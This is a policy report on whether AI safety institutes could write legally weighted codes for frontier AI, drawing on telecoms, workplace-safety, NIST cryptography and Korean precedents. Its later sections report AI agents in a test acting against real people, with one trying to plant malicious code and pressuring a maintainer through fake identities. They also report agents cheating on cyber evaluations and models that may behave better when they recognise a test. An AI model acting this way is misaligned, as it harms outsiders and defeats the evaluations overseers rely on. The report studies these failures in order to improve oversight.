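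None of this would make such a code invalid. The two committees set standards for good law-making, but Parliament can depart from them, and the 1974 Act has given codes this much force for half a century. Ministers have also rejected some of the committees' recommendations. Peers would probably still raise these points about an AI bill, and the safeguards they would ask for are reasonable.

One safeguard is the procedure for the Highway Code, under which the minister must lay most changes before Parliament for 40 days and either House can block them. In 2016–17, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee wanted a stricter procedure for a data-sharing code, requiring both Houses to approve the first version but allowing a lighter process for revisions. That would suit an AI code, since the first version would contain most of the difficult choices.

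Public consultation also helps, because companies can point out impractical advice before it becomes official. The Ministry of Justice's *Consultation on guidance about commercial organisations preventing bribery* (2010), for example, ran for eight weeks and included the draft guidance and illustrative scenarios. But the delegated powers committee has rejected the argument that consultation can replace scrutiny by Parliament, because the two have different aims.

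MPs should ideally see the code before they vote on the Act that would give it force. In 2018, the Constitution Committee complained that ministers had published a draft code for a bill on "hostile activity" only after the Commons had finished with the bill and the Lords were well into their detailed scrutiny. The committee concluded that "Guidance is not legislation and should not be treated as such" (quoted in Public Law for Everyone's *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Delegated Powers*, 2018). AISI's lack of powers helps here, because it can publish a full draft without waiting for a bill. MPs could then read the week-long test before deciding whether to attach criminal consequences to it.

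### Later versions of the code

If an Act refers to a code "as amended", whoever amends the code can change the law's practical effect without a new Act. Suppose AISI extends the recommended test from one week to three. A developer whose one-week test used to be enough may then have to justify itself in a criminal court. Sub-delegation is when someone to whom Parliament has given law-making power passes it on to another body. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee considers this potentially worse for democratic accountability than giving the power to a minister alone. A reference to AISI's code "as amended" would raise the same concern, even if the Act gave AISI the power directly.

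Legislatures routinely give legal effect to whatever version of a document is current. The Highway Code and approved workplace safety codes have effect as revised, and workplace safety regulations can refer to almost any document in its latest form. Ohio ties its defence to the "current version" of each framework, and Texas to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. An Act could instead fix one edition, which would make the law very certain but would soon leave courts applying tests designed for obsolete models.

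It is better to control how revisions take effect. Changes to an approved workplace safety code need consultation and the Secretary of State's consent, just as the original code did. Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt to a revised framework, but Texas's NIST clause gives them no such period, so a company could fall out of compliance as soon as NIST published a new profile.

A year would be far too long for frontier AI. The Highway Code's 40 days sounds more realistic, but the count stops during longer parliamentary recesses, so a revision laid just before the summer break might not take effect until well into the autumn. Parliament could allow urgent changes to apply immediately and lapse unless both Houses approved them within a few weeks, as it has for some emergency regulations. AISI would presumably need that option if it found that a standard containment test no longer worked.

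Sub-delegation is less troubling when the code only provides a defence. A business in Ohio that ignores a revised NIST framework may lose its protection from certain lawsuits, but the revision does not make it guilty of anything. A legislature wary of giving power to an institute could start with such a defence and later consider penalties for departing from the code.

### American guidance and public comment

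In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a federal agency to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones before it makes a binding rule. An agency can issue guidance without these steps because guidance is not supposed to bind anyone. If the agency treats its guidance as binding in practice, a court may decide that it was really a rule and set it aside for lack of notice and comment.

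A developer facing a penalty could make that argument about a CAISI code. CAISI could reply that it had no power to bind anyone and that Congress had chosen to give its code legal effect. That reply is fairly strong if the code is only evidence, but weaker if departing from the code almost guarantees a penalty, because developers would then have to treat it as a rule whatever CAISI called it.

The simplest solution is to use notice and comment from the start. NIST has already taken public comments on two drafts of its misuse guidelines, so the procedure would be familiar, though the guidelines' slow progress suggests that the code could be delayed too. Congress could also have the Secretary of Commerce issue the code as a regulation, which the House draft's rule-making power might allow. CAISI could then concentrate on the content.

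State laws like Ohio's avoid part of this problem, because the state legislature gives the NIST framework its legal effect and NIST does not have to treat it as binding. But they make the delegation problem a little worse, because Ohio's legislators do not control the federal agency that writes the next version, though they can remove the framework from their list.

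## What happened when other expert bodies without powers wrote benchmarks

Technical bodies that cannot fine anyone have written safety and security standards for decades. Some of their work has become part of the law, and some went unused while people died from the hazards it covered. The four cases closest to the proposed AI code are Britain's telecoms security code, American limits on workplace hazards, NIST's cybersecurity documents and South Korea's new AI law.

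### Britain's telecoms security code

The nearest British precedent for an AISI draft issued by a minister comes from telecoms. In July 2019 a government review concluded that the existing rules were not making phone and broadband networks secure enough. Experts at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ and does not regulate companies, analysed the sector's weaknesses and wrote draft guidance. This guidance supplied the technical content of the *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) from DSIT, the science department that housed AISI until this year's reorganisation.

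The code is the most detailed of three layers of law. Parliament imposed general security duties on telecoms companies, ministers made regulations listing specific requirements, and the code explains how to meet both. The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* added the rules about the code to the Communications Act 2003, as sections 105E to 105I. The minister must publish a draft, consult the regulator Ofcom and affected companies, and lay the draft before Parliament, where either House can block it within 40 days.

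Those sections do not mention the NCSC. They let the minister make any changes "the Secretary of State considers appropriate" after consultation, so a minister could lawfully overrule the experts who wrote the first draft. The government has promised in the code to discuss every proposed change with the NCSC. If Parliament copied this arrangement for AI without naming AISI in the Act, AISI would have to rely on a similar promise.

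Under section 105H, a company is not liable merely because it departs from the code. But a court "must take into account" any provision it thinks relevant that was in force at the time in question. Ofcom must do the same when it assesses companies or enforces their duties. This gives the code about as much weight as approved money laundering guidance, and less than an approved workplace safety code.

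Unlike those examples, the Act lets Ofcom act on a reasonable suspicion that a company is not following the code, by directing the company to say whether that is true and explain why. With a similar rule, the developer in the ambulance example might have had to defend its two-day check in writing before anyone was hurt. That could protect patients better than a strong presumption at trial, but it requires a regulator, and Britain has none for frontier AI.

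The NCSC does not enforce the rules. It will not report a company to Ofcom for breaking them or tell a company whether its measures comply, which only Ofcom can decide. An engineer can therefore ask the NCSC about a weak point in a network with less fear of starting an investigation. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to preserve this kind of trust for AISI. However, the separation is incomplete because the NCSC advises Ofcom on request and the two bodies have agreed to share information.

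The drafters also mixed firm advice with looser advice. DSIT uses "shall" for a measure that probably has only one workable technical solution, "should" for the best solution in most cases where known alternatives exist, and "may" where several options would do. The code sets earlier dates on some measures for companies with relevant turnover of £1 billion or more than for those with £50 million to £1 billion, and smaller companies are not expected to follow it. An AI code could use the same three verbs, which would help with the software industry's complaint that NIST's misuse guidelines did not mark which recommendations were aspirational.

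The government took years to issue the code and years to update it. The regulations took effect on 1 October 2022 and the first version of the code followed on 1 December, according to Wiggin's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice now in force*. That was almost three and a half years after the review, even though ministers had a pressing reason to act. The government brought in the 2021 Act to restrict the Chinese company Huawei's equipment in British networks, according to ISPreview's *Gov Set to Update 2022 UK Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2025). DSIT proposed an update in August 2025 and issued it on 14 July 2026, when the first version had been in use for more than three and a half years.

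In the meantime, the code points companies to newer advice on the NCSC's website. This is a sensible way to keep up with attackers, but section 105H covers only the code, so no court has to consider the newer advice. Similarly, if AISI published an urgent warning about a containment test between editions of an AI code and a developer ignored it, a court would probably not have to consider the warning.

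The same department produced a code on the cyber security of AI much faster, without an Act behind it. DSIT opened its consultation in May 2024 and published the code in January 2025. In DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported a voluntary code that would lead to a global standard. Some wanted mandatory requirements immediately. Only 45% thought the draft gave developers and others enough detail, but officials kept extra detail out of the code because they did not want it to be prescriptive. They hired the IT company Kainos to write a separate guide, which NCSC officials reviewed. Eight months is encouragingly fast for a code on AI, but this one left out much of the detail a court would need.

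### Exposure limits in American workplaces

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studies what makes American workers ill and recommends how much of a dangerous substance they can safely breathe, but it cannot make an employer comply. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, sets the binding limits, inspects workplaces and punishes violations. A NIOSH recommendation has to go through OSHA's rule-making before it becomes a legal limit.

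That process is slow. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months, and the slowest, on construction scaffolds, took 19 years. More than a quarter took over ten years, according to 2012 testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour policy. OSHA also issued fewer standards over time, finishing 47 of the 58 before 2000 and only 11 afterwards.

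Court rulings explain much of the delay and why many recommendations never became binding. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a new limit for benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because OSHA had not found that the existing limit left workers at "significant risk". OSHA now generally has to produce a numerical risk assessment for each health standard. It must also show that employers in each industry have the technology to comply and can afford to. Its staff usually gather this evidence by visiting workplaces, and they depend on employers to let them in. Good evidence from NIOSH that a substance is harmful is therefore not enough for OSHA to act.

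OSHA tried to avoid the problem by setting or updating limits for more than 400 air contaminants in one rule. The rule took 15 months, less than any other standard GAO studied. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately. Labor Department officials told GAO that the ruling discouraged them from combining standards again, so hundreds of old limits stayed in force.

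Politics was also partly to blame. Officials said that OSHA's leaders typically serve about three years and that new ones tend to change its priorities. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five or so, to a standard for preventing injuries from repetitive or awkward work, which delayed other standards. Congress then cancelled the finished rule.

OSHA also made poor use of its experts. GAO found that it had worked closely with NIOSH on a few substances but had not coordinated with it consistently. Both agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation that they collaborate more regularly. Better coordination would have saved some work but could not have changed what the courts required or persuaded an unwilling political appointee.

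The Chemical Safety Board, another expert body, investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules. It recommended that OSHA regulate explosive dust. Two years later, a sugar dust explosion at a refinery in Georgia killed 14 people, and three years after that, iron dust explosions in Tennessee killed five more. According to Senate testimony, OSHA still had no rule nearly six years after the board's warning. A rule might not have prevented these deaths, but the board had correctly identified the danger and could not make anyone act on it.

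Deadlines seem to help. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of deadlines, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures. It still supports setting a deadline for a minister who receives a draft AI code, and suggests that the deadline would work better if Parliament also removed some steps.

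OSHA's emergency power has been much less useful. OSHA can impose a temporary standard immediately if workers face "grave danger", but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine temporary standards this way between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them at least in part. In the asbestos case, OSHA estimated that six months of a lower exposure limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA had not used the power again by 2012.

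A recommendation that no regulator adopts can still have some legal value. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognized" hazards that could cause death or serious injury, and OSHA can enforce that duty without a specific standard. A NIOSH warning would presumably help prove that an industry recognised a hazard. But officials told GAO that general-duty cases take a lot of work and may not be viable when a hazard is just emerging, which is when an AI institute's warnings would matter most.

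### NIST and the random number generator

NIST cannot punish a company for ignoring its cybersecurity documents, yet many companies have to follow them. A 2002 law made NIST responsible for security standards for federal computer systems other than national security ones. According to NIST, American industry and other countries then widely adopted the standards. Government buyers also pass requirements on to their suppliers. Defence contracts, for example, commonly require companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST's SP 800-171. The Ohio and Texas legal defences already described give some companies another reason to follow NIST's work.

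Procurement could give an AI code practical force without a new criminal offence. As soon as the code existed, a health service could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not carried out the recommended tests. But a contract binds only companies that want the customer's business. It would not help the hospital in the original example if the attacker had used a model from a developer that sold nothing to the state.

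In 2006 NIST made a mistake that its influence made much more serious. It published a standard containing several methods of generating random numbers, which encryption depends on because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, had a structure that could hide a back door.

The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure common in cryptography. It calculates *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce its next secret number. Working backwards from *sQ* to *s* is not feasible. But if whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, they could multiply the output by *d* to get the next secret number, since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and then predict everything that followed. The generator throws away 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can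 try all 65,536 possibilities. An outsider who did not know *d* would see nothing wrong with the numbers.

In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden claimed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had used its influence over NIST to insert a back door in the generator. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* describes the damage to NIST's reputation among cryptographers. A timeline by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, records that in autumn 2013 NIST advised the public to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment.

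In February 2014, NIST's director asked its advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to arrange a review. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest. NIST says it gave them internal emails and meeting notes, and later released its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. The experts wrote separate reports because federal law did not allow them to issue a joint one. In July the committee published its own conclusions in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014).

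The experts found several procedural weaknesses behind the generator's inclusion. NIST lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, although outside cryptographers had raised concerns. The committee accepted that NIST could keep taking the NSA's advice, but said NIST "must be in a position to assess it and reject it when warranted". It recommended hiring more specialists and involving outside cryptographers more closely. The review did not settle whether the NSA had planted a weakness, because its terms of reference covered only NIST's procedures.

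NIST (2015) described its response. It had removed the generator from a draft revised standard in April 2014. It would publish all comments on future drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It was creating an appeals process for people who thought it had not followed its own procedures, and planned to review each standard regularly. It put an extra $6 million into cryptographic security work and began revising its memorandum with the NSA.

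These are good reforms, and most of them would suit AISI or CAISI. But they came after the generator had spent about eight years in a standard that much of the world trusted. The 2002 law directed NIST to consult the NSA, so NIST could not end the relationship, but it could make sure that it understood the NSA's advice and that outsiders could see it.

An AI institute could repeat the mistake with a different adviser. Suppose a developer tells AISI that a new monitoring system makes a week of containment testing unnecessary, and nobody at AISI understands the system well enough to disagree. AISI might then accept the claim of the company that would gain most and shorten the test for every developer.

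### The Korean institute

South Korea has already given its AI safety institute the kind of statutory footing that British ministers promised AISI in 2025, through an AI Basic Act that passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials described the Act's safety duties for frontier AI as the first in the world with legal force, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

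South Korea's AI Basic Act covers the institute in Article 12 and safety duties in Article 32, according to a list of articles published by KLRI (2026), a Korean legal research body. The Act called for the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute to research and analyse AI safety risks. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* says the institute had already opened in November 2024. The Act therefore gave an existing body a firmer basis. Asia News Network adds that the institute will oversee assessments of safety and trustworthiness.

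Yet the Ministry of Science and ICT issues the guidance on how to comply. It released guidelines on the Article 32 duties on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*. It then drafted a binding notice, because Article 32 leaves the detailed method of compliance to one. The institute's researchers may well have helped with both documents, but they are in the ministry's name and the ministry can change them.

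Korea's AI Safety Institute, in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), announced a Korean-language guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts led the drafting of the code. It is not binding, but the institute warns that a company that does not use it may find it harder to prove that it has met its legal duties. The institute's guide explains the European code to Korean developers, while a Korean ministry writes Korea's own rules.

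The binding notice was still a draft in August 2026. The fullest account of it comes from a critic, the software industry group BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) explains that Article 32 applies only to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The company responsible has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for incidents, and send the results to the minister.

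Under the draft, a company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. It would have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it would prevent a repeat. BSA considered these deadlines too short and asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a group of experts, including BSA, had finished reviewing the Act.

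BSA has an obvious interest in delay, but one of its complaints would worry any court. The draft counts fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, towards the 10^26 total, but does not define how large a change makes the company that fine-tunes a model responsible for it. A small company could fine-tune a model just below the threshold, push it over, and become responsible for risks from the original training, which it never saw, while the original developer might have no obligations. The ministry had a safety institute to advise it, but its draft still left open who must carry out the precautions.

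The uncertainty posed little risk to Korean companies at first, because the ministry promised at least a year without administrative fines, according to MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. That was a fair way to introduce duties whose details were still changing. It also means the Korean scheme is useful evidence about who writes the rules, but not yet about whether the rules make anyone more careful.

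### The record compared

| Case | Who drafted | Who issued | Who enforces | How long it took | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK telecoms security code | NCSC experts, then government officials | The minister, after Parliament had 40 days to object | Ofcom | Almost three and a half years from review to first code, and about 11 months to revise it | Advice issued between editions has no weight under section 105H |
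| US workplace limits | NIOSH recommends a limit and OSHA drafts the rule | OSHA | OSHA | Seven years and nine months on average | Recommendations had no legal effect, and courts struck down faster methods |
| NIST's random number standard | NIST, relying too much on the NSA | NIST | Government agencies and buyers, mainly through their own rules and contracts | About eight years before NIST dropped the suspect generator from its draft | NIST could not properly judge its adviser's work |
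| South Korea's AI safety duties | The science ministry | The science ministry | The science ministry | Guidelines 13 months after the Act passed, with the binding notice still in draft at 20 months | Key terms lacked definitions while experts were already reviewing the Act |

### Carrying the cases over to frontier AI

The NCSC's draft became an official code, while many NIOSH recommendations were never adopted. Power cannot explain the difference, because neither body had any over companies. The NCSC was writing for ministers who wanted telecoms rules, and Parliament passed an Act setting out how courts should treat them. NIOSH had to interest a regulator with many other priorities, which then had to defend each rule in court. AISI is somewhere between the two, because ministers want its standards but no Act sets out how courts should treat them.

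An AI code should be quicker to write than an OSHA standard because there are few frontier developers. OSHA covers more than eight million worksites and has to study every industry that uses a chemical, whereas AISI could talk to all the leading developers in a few weeks. GAO compared OSHA with the American mine safety agency, which is a more relevant example for AI. The mine agency regulates one industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and has a dedicated research group within NIOSH. It had issued five emergency standards since 1987, and nobody had challenged any of them in court.

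However, even the telecoms code's 11-month revision would be too slow for AI. Common practice is also weak evidence of good practice when there are only about a dozen companies to learn from, because they may all have neglected the same precaution.

A bigger difficulty is that the field is young. The NCSC could draw on decades of attacks on networks when it decided that a measure had only one workable solution. Very few AI precautions would deserve a "shall" on that test, and a sample rule requiring 40 hours of expert attack would surely be a "should". The American rulings show the risk of claiming too much. A court rejected projections about asbestos, which doctors had studied for decades, and it might be even less impressed by an estimate of how many deaths an extra week of containment testing would prevent.

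That problem depends partly on how the legislature writes the law. OSHA has to support its standards with "substantial evidence", whereas the mine safety agency faces an easier test. Section 105H of the Communications Act avoids much of the problem because a court can accept that a company had a good reason to depart from the telecoms code. An AI code with that status could include sensible precautions before anyone had proved exactly how much harm they prevent. The legislature could wait to adopt the stronger workplace safety model until there was better evidence for particular tests.

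The telecoms example helps least with foreign companies. A phone company with masts and cables in Britain cannot easily leave, so Ofcom's fines are a serious threat. A developer in California can serve British customers from abroad, or decline to offer them its newest model. South Korea requires foreign AI companies to name a local representative, according to the introduction to CSET's translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). This gives officials someone to contact, but the representative cannot make engineers abroad run another test.

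CAISI is better placed than AISI to influence developers through government purchasing, because most of the leading developers are American and sell to the US government. A purchasing rule based on a CAISI code could affect them quickly. AISI would have less influence as an adviser to a government buyer, though developers would find it harder to ignore a code that several governments used in their contracts.

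Other governments would have to trust the code first. NIST's standards spread abroad because people in other countries thought they were sound, and the 2014 review was partly meant to reassure "international partners" that they still were. AISI works closely with the NCSC, and another country might reasonably wonder whether an intelligence agency had shaped a rule about which weaknesses to test for. AISI could reduce that suspicion by publishing what the NCSC and the developers said about its drafts, as NIST now does with the NSA's comments.

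## Whether the institutes have the science, money and staff to write a code and keep it current

NIST kept a suspect random number generator in its standard for about eight years, partly because it had too few cryptographers who could question the NSA's advice. An AI institute could also run short of specialists. Even with enough specialists, it would have to write parts of the code before anyone knew how to measure what those parts were meant to control.

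### Precautions ready for a code

Several precautions need little new science. An institute could tell developers to test each model before release and keep full records, restrict access to the model's weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy it), report serious incidents by a deadline, and offer a powerful new model to a small group first. In the hospital case, a court could learn from the records whether the developer had tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks, and what the testers had found, without having to decide whether the model was safe.

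British ministers were already encouraging developers to publish their safety policies when the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023. California has since put some of these practices into law through Senate Bill 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

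OpenAI proposed a federal framework for frontier AI in June 2026. Khan (2026) reviewed it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, to assess what the government would have to build before each part could work. Khan judged that published safety reports were closest to ready, because developers and California already had templates for them, and that protecting whistleblowers would also be fairly easy.

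Khan was warier about incident reporting, although it has wide support. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. An institute could shorten the argument over what counts as an AI incident by listing examples in the code, such as an agent that acts on someone else's computers without permission. Developers would still argue about unlisted cases, but reporting of the obvious ones could begin before those arguments were settled.

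Staged release is also practical. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment-focused review before it let its staff make wider use of agents built on its Mythos Preview model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The think tank wants developers to rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and good incident handling. A code could require stages and specify who may use the model at each one, but its writers would still largely be guessing whether a stage should last a day or a month.

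Proving that a model is safe enough is much harder. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years, whereas a new model has no such record and may not behave like the one before it.

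*Investigating models for misalignment*, which AISI published in November 2025, was similarly cautious, describing tests for misalignment as "still nascent". An alignment test has to establish whether a model will do something when it gets the chance, whereas a capability test only has to establish whether it can. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, acknowledged that researchers do not yet understand the limits of many monitoring techniques and repeated a warning from May that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

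There is more agreement about how to run a test. According to the AI Security Institute, the guidance that the international network of institutes completed in July covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping proper logs. The network plans to focus on agents in its next round of work. An institute could put most of this guidance into a code now. A court could then decide whether a developer had tested its model properly, but not whether the result was good enough.

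### What a cheap test can miss

Evaluators usually limit how much computing an agent can use during a test, often by capping the number of tokens, the chunks of text it reads and writes as it plans, tries commands and corrects its mistakes. In July 2026 AISI published research that tested frontier models on seven benchmarks with different computing budgets. Success rates rose by as much as 25 percent with more computing, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The gains were especially large in cybersecurity and software development. Tasks that would take a human expert longer also took more tokens, and newer models gained the most from a bigger budget.

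AISI also found in *More compute, more capability* that the limit affected how fast the best models appeared to be improving. AISI and the security company Irregular had already concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators needed large token budgets to understand what recent models could do.

If extra computing never makes an agent worse, a test with a limited budget shows only the minimum that the agent can do. A developer might let its agent spend $50 on a simulated attack on a hospital, see it fail, and release the model. A criminal gang could then let the same agent spend $5,000. A cheap test that finds a danger is a good reason to act, but one that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. AISI warned that underestimating what agents can do could distort decisions about releasing models and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's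 *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and look more closely where they find something. That is sensible for deciding what to study next, but a code should not let a developer clear a model with a light test. A better rule would require the developer to keep raising the budget until the score levelled off. A note from METR (2026) supports this approach. If a score hardly changes with spending, the evaluator can just report it, but if it keeps rising, the measure has to take the spending into account. Where the score never levels off at an affordable price, the code would have to name a budget, such as what an organised gang could plausibly spend.

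Other errors can make a model look more capable than it is. In July the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that gets the answer through a loophole may not have the skill the test was meant to measure, so someone has to read the logs before relying on the score.

Models can also look better behaved than they are. In October AISI published results from a simulated replay of its July incident with newer Claude models. These models attacked less often, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. A code that set a pass mark for good behaviour would have to account for this uncertainty, and nobody yet has a dependable way to do that.

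### The July 2026 incident

AISI's most serious failure was that agents it was testing on simulated cyberattacks acted against real people or organisations. To see what the models could do at their most capable, AISI had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. Agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

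In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

AISI attributed the behaviour to the agents' persistence in trying to finish a difficult task. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had what they needed to succeed. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and said it could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

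Anthropic first said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, after its own assessment, it described the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". So both organisations accepted that something had gone wrong on their own side, which is more candour than a court could expect from a developer facing prosecution.

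The table compares AISI's conduct with precautions it might reasonably put in a code. The precautions are hypothetical, but most follow from changes AISI made afterwards.

| Possible precaution | What AISI did in July | Would it have complied? |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict agents' internet access to what the test needs | It left access open so that agents could download tools | No |
| Monitor risky tests while they run | It relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the fourth day | No |
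| Reconsider old decisions about risk as models improve | It kept a decision made for earlier, weaker models | No |
| Check the task and tell the agent what it must not do | It set up some tasks wrongly and did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone | No |
| Stop an incident quickly once someone notices it | It ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert | Yes |
| Tell those affected and publish an account | It told the code-hosting site GitHub, contacted others affected, and published its findings about a week later | Probably |

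Allowing the internet access would be the hardest failure to defend in court. AISI already used finely tuned network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew about the precaution and could have applied it here. A developer in the same position would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable.

AISI pointed out that these settings had been common practice among evaluators, which partly excuses it. But if AISI had written a code based on common practice in June 2026, the code would have allowed the test that went wrong in July. Anthropic found four similar incidents in evaluations built by one of its partners, in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet even though Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

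AISI wrote about unsanctioned behaviour by agents, while Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies". A victim would probably see it more as Willison did. An AI offence would have to specify whether the organisation running a test was responsible for what its agents did. A code would be more credible if it applied to the institute's own tests as well as to developers'.

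AISI's response to the test is a better sign of its fitness to write a code than the test itself. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests. Most evaluations could then resume.

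These changes would make a good first draft of a chapter on containing agents. AISI made them with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, so it would be sensible for the two bodies to write that chapter together. The Australian Signals Directorate has also published guidance on the subject, *Securing AI testing environments*. The incident is weak evidence about AISI's ability to write other chapters, because someone can be very good at finding jailbreaks and still leave a network too open.

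### Money and people

AISI is much better funded than CAISI. The figures for new or proposed money come from official documents, but those for current budgets come from Transformer's reporting.

| Institute | Money | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Almost six times CAISI's funding | Mid-2026 | Transformer |
| AISI | An additional £120 million | Announced in October 2026, with no period given | HM Treasury announcement |
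| CAISI | About $15 million | $10 million from Congress this year, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund | Transformer |
| CAISI | $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | Proposed in the AI Security and Innovation Act | Text of the bill |
| CAISI | $100 million a year | Proposed in the draft Great American AI Act | Text of the draft |

Transformer's comparison implies that AISI has a little under $90 million a year. This roughly matches the £400 million until the end of the decade that the Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024. Spread evenly over six years, that is about £67 million a year, or $87 million at $1.30 to the pound.

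The extra £120 million is harder to interpret because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify how many years it covers. If spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, nearly half of AISI's estimated annual budget, but if spent in one year it would almost triple that budget. The Treasury said the money was for testing and research, including "developing technical standards", so AISI could presumably spend some of it on work that would later go into a code.

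Congress has been less generous. The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the American institute in law and authorise $20 million a year for it, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending bills. The Act would give the institute no power to make or enforce rules, and would expire after five years. Transformer reports that some members wanted to offer more money, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million.

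Staffing may be a bigger problem than funding for computers. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer reports that it has over three times as many staff as CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has recruited leading specialists despite paying less than private companies. The House bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, with pay capped at the Vice President's salary. If CAISI hired all 15 and divided them evenly among cyberattacks, biological weapons, safeguards, monitoring and loss of control, each subject would have three. One resignation could leave a chapter of the code without anyone able to judge a proposed change.

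Khan likewise thinks that hiring scarce experts would limit CAISI more than computing would, even at $100 million a year, because testing a model is much cheaper than training one. A rough calculation supports this for now. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation that runs each of 107 tasks five times, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. That is at most 26.75 billion tokens, which would cost about $134,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Evaluating 20 models a year would cost about $2.7 million. CAISI could afford that on $20 million, although it would also need tests in other fields and people to read the results.

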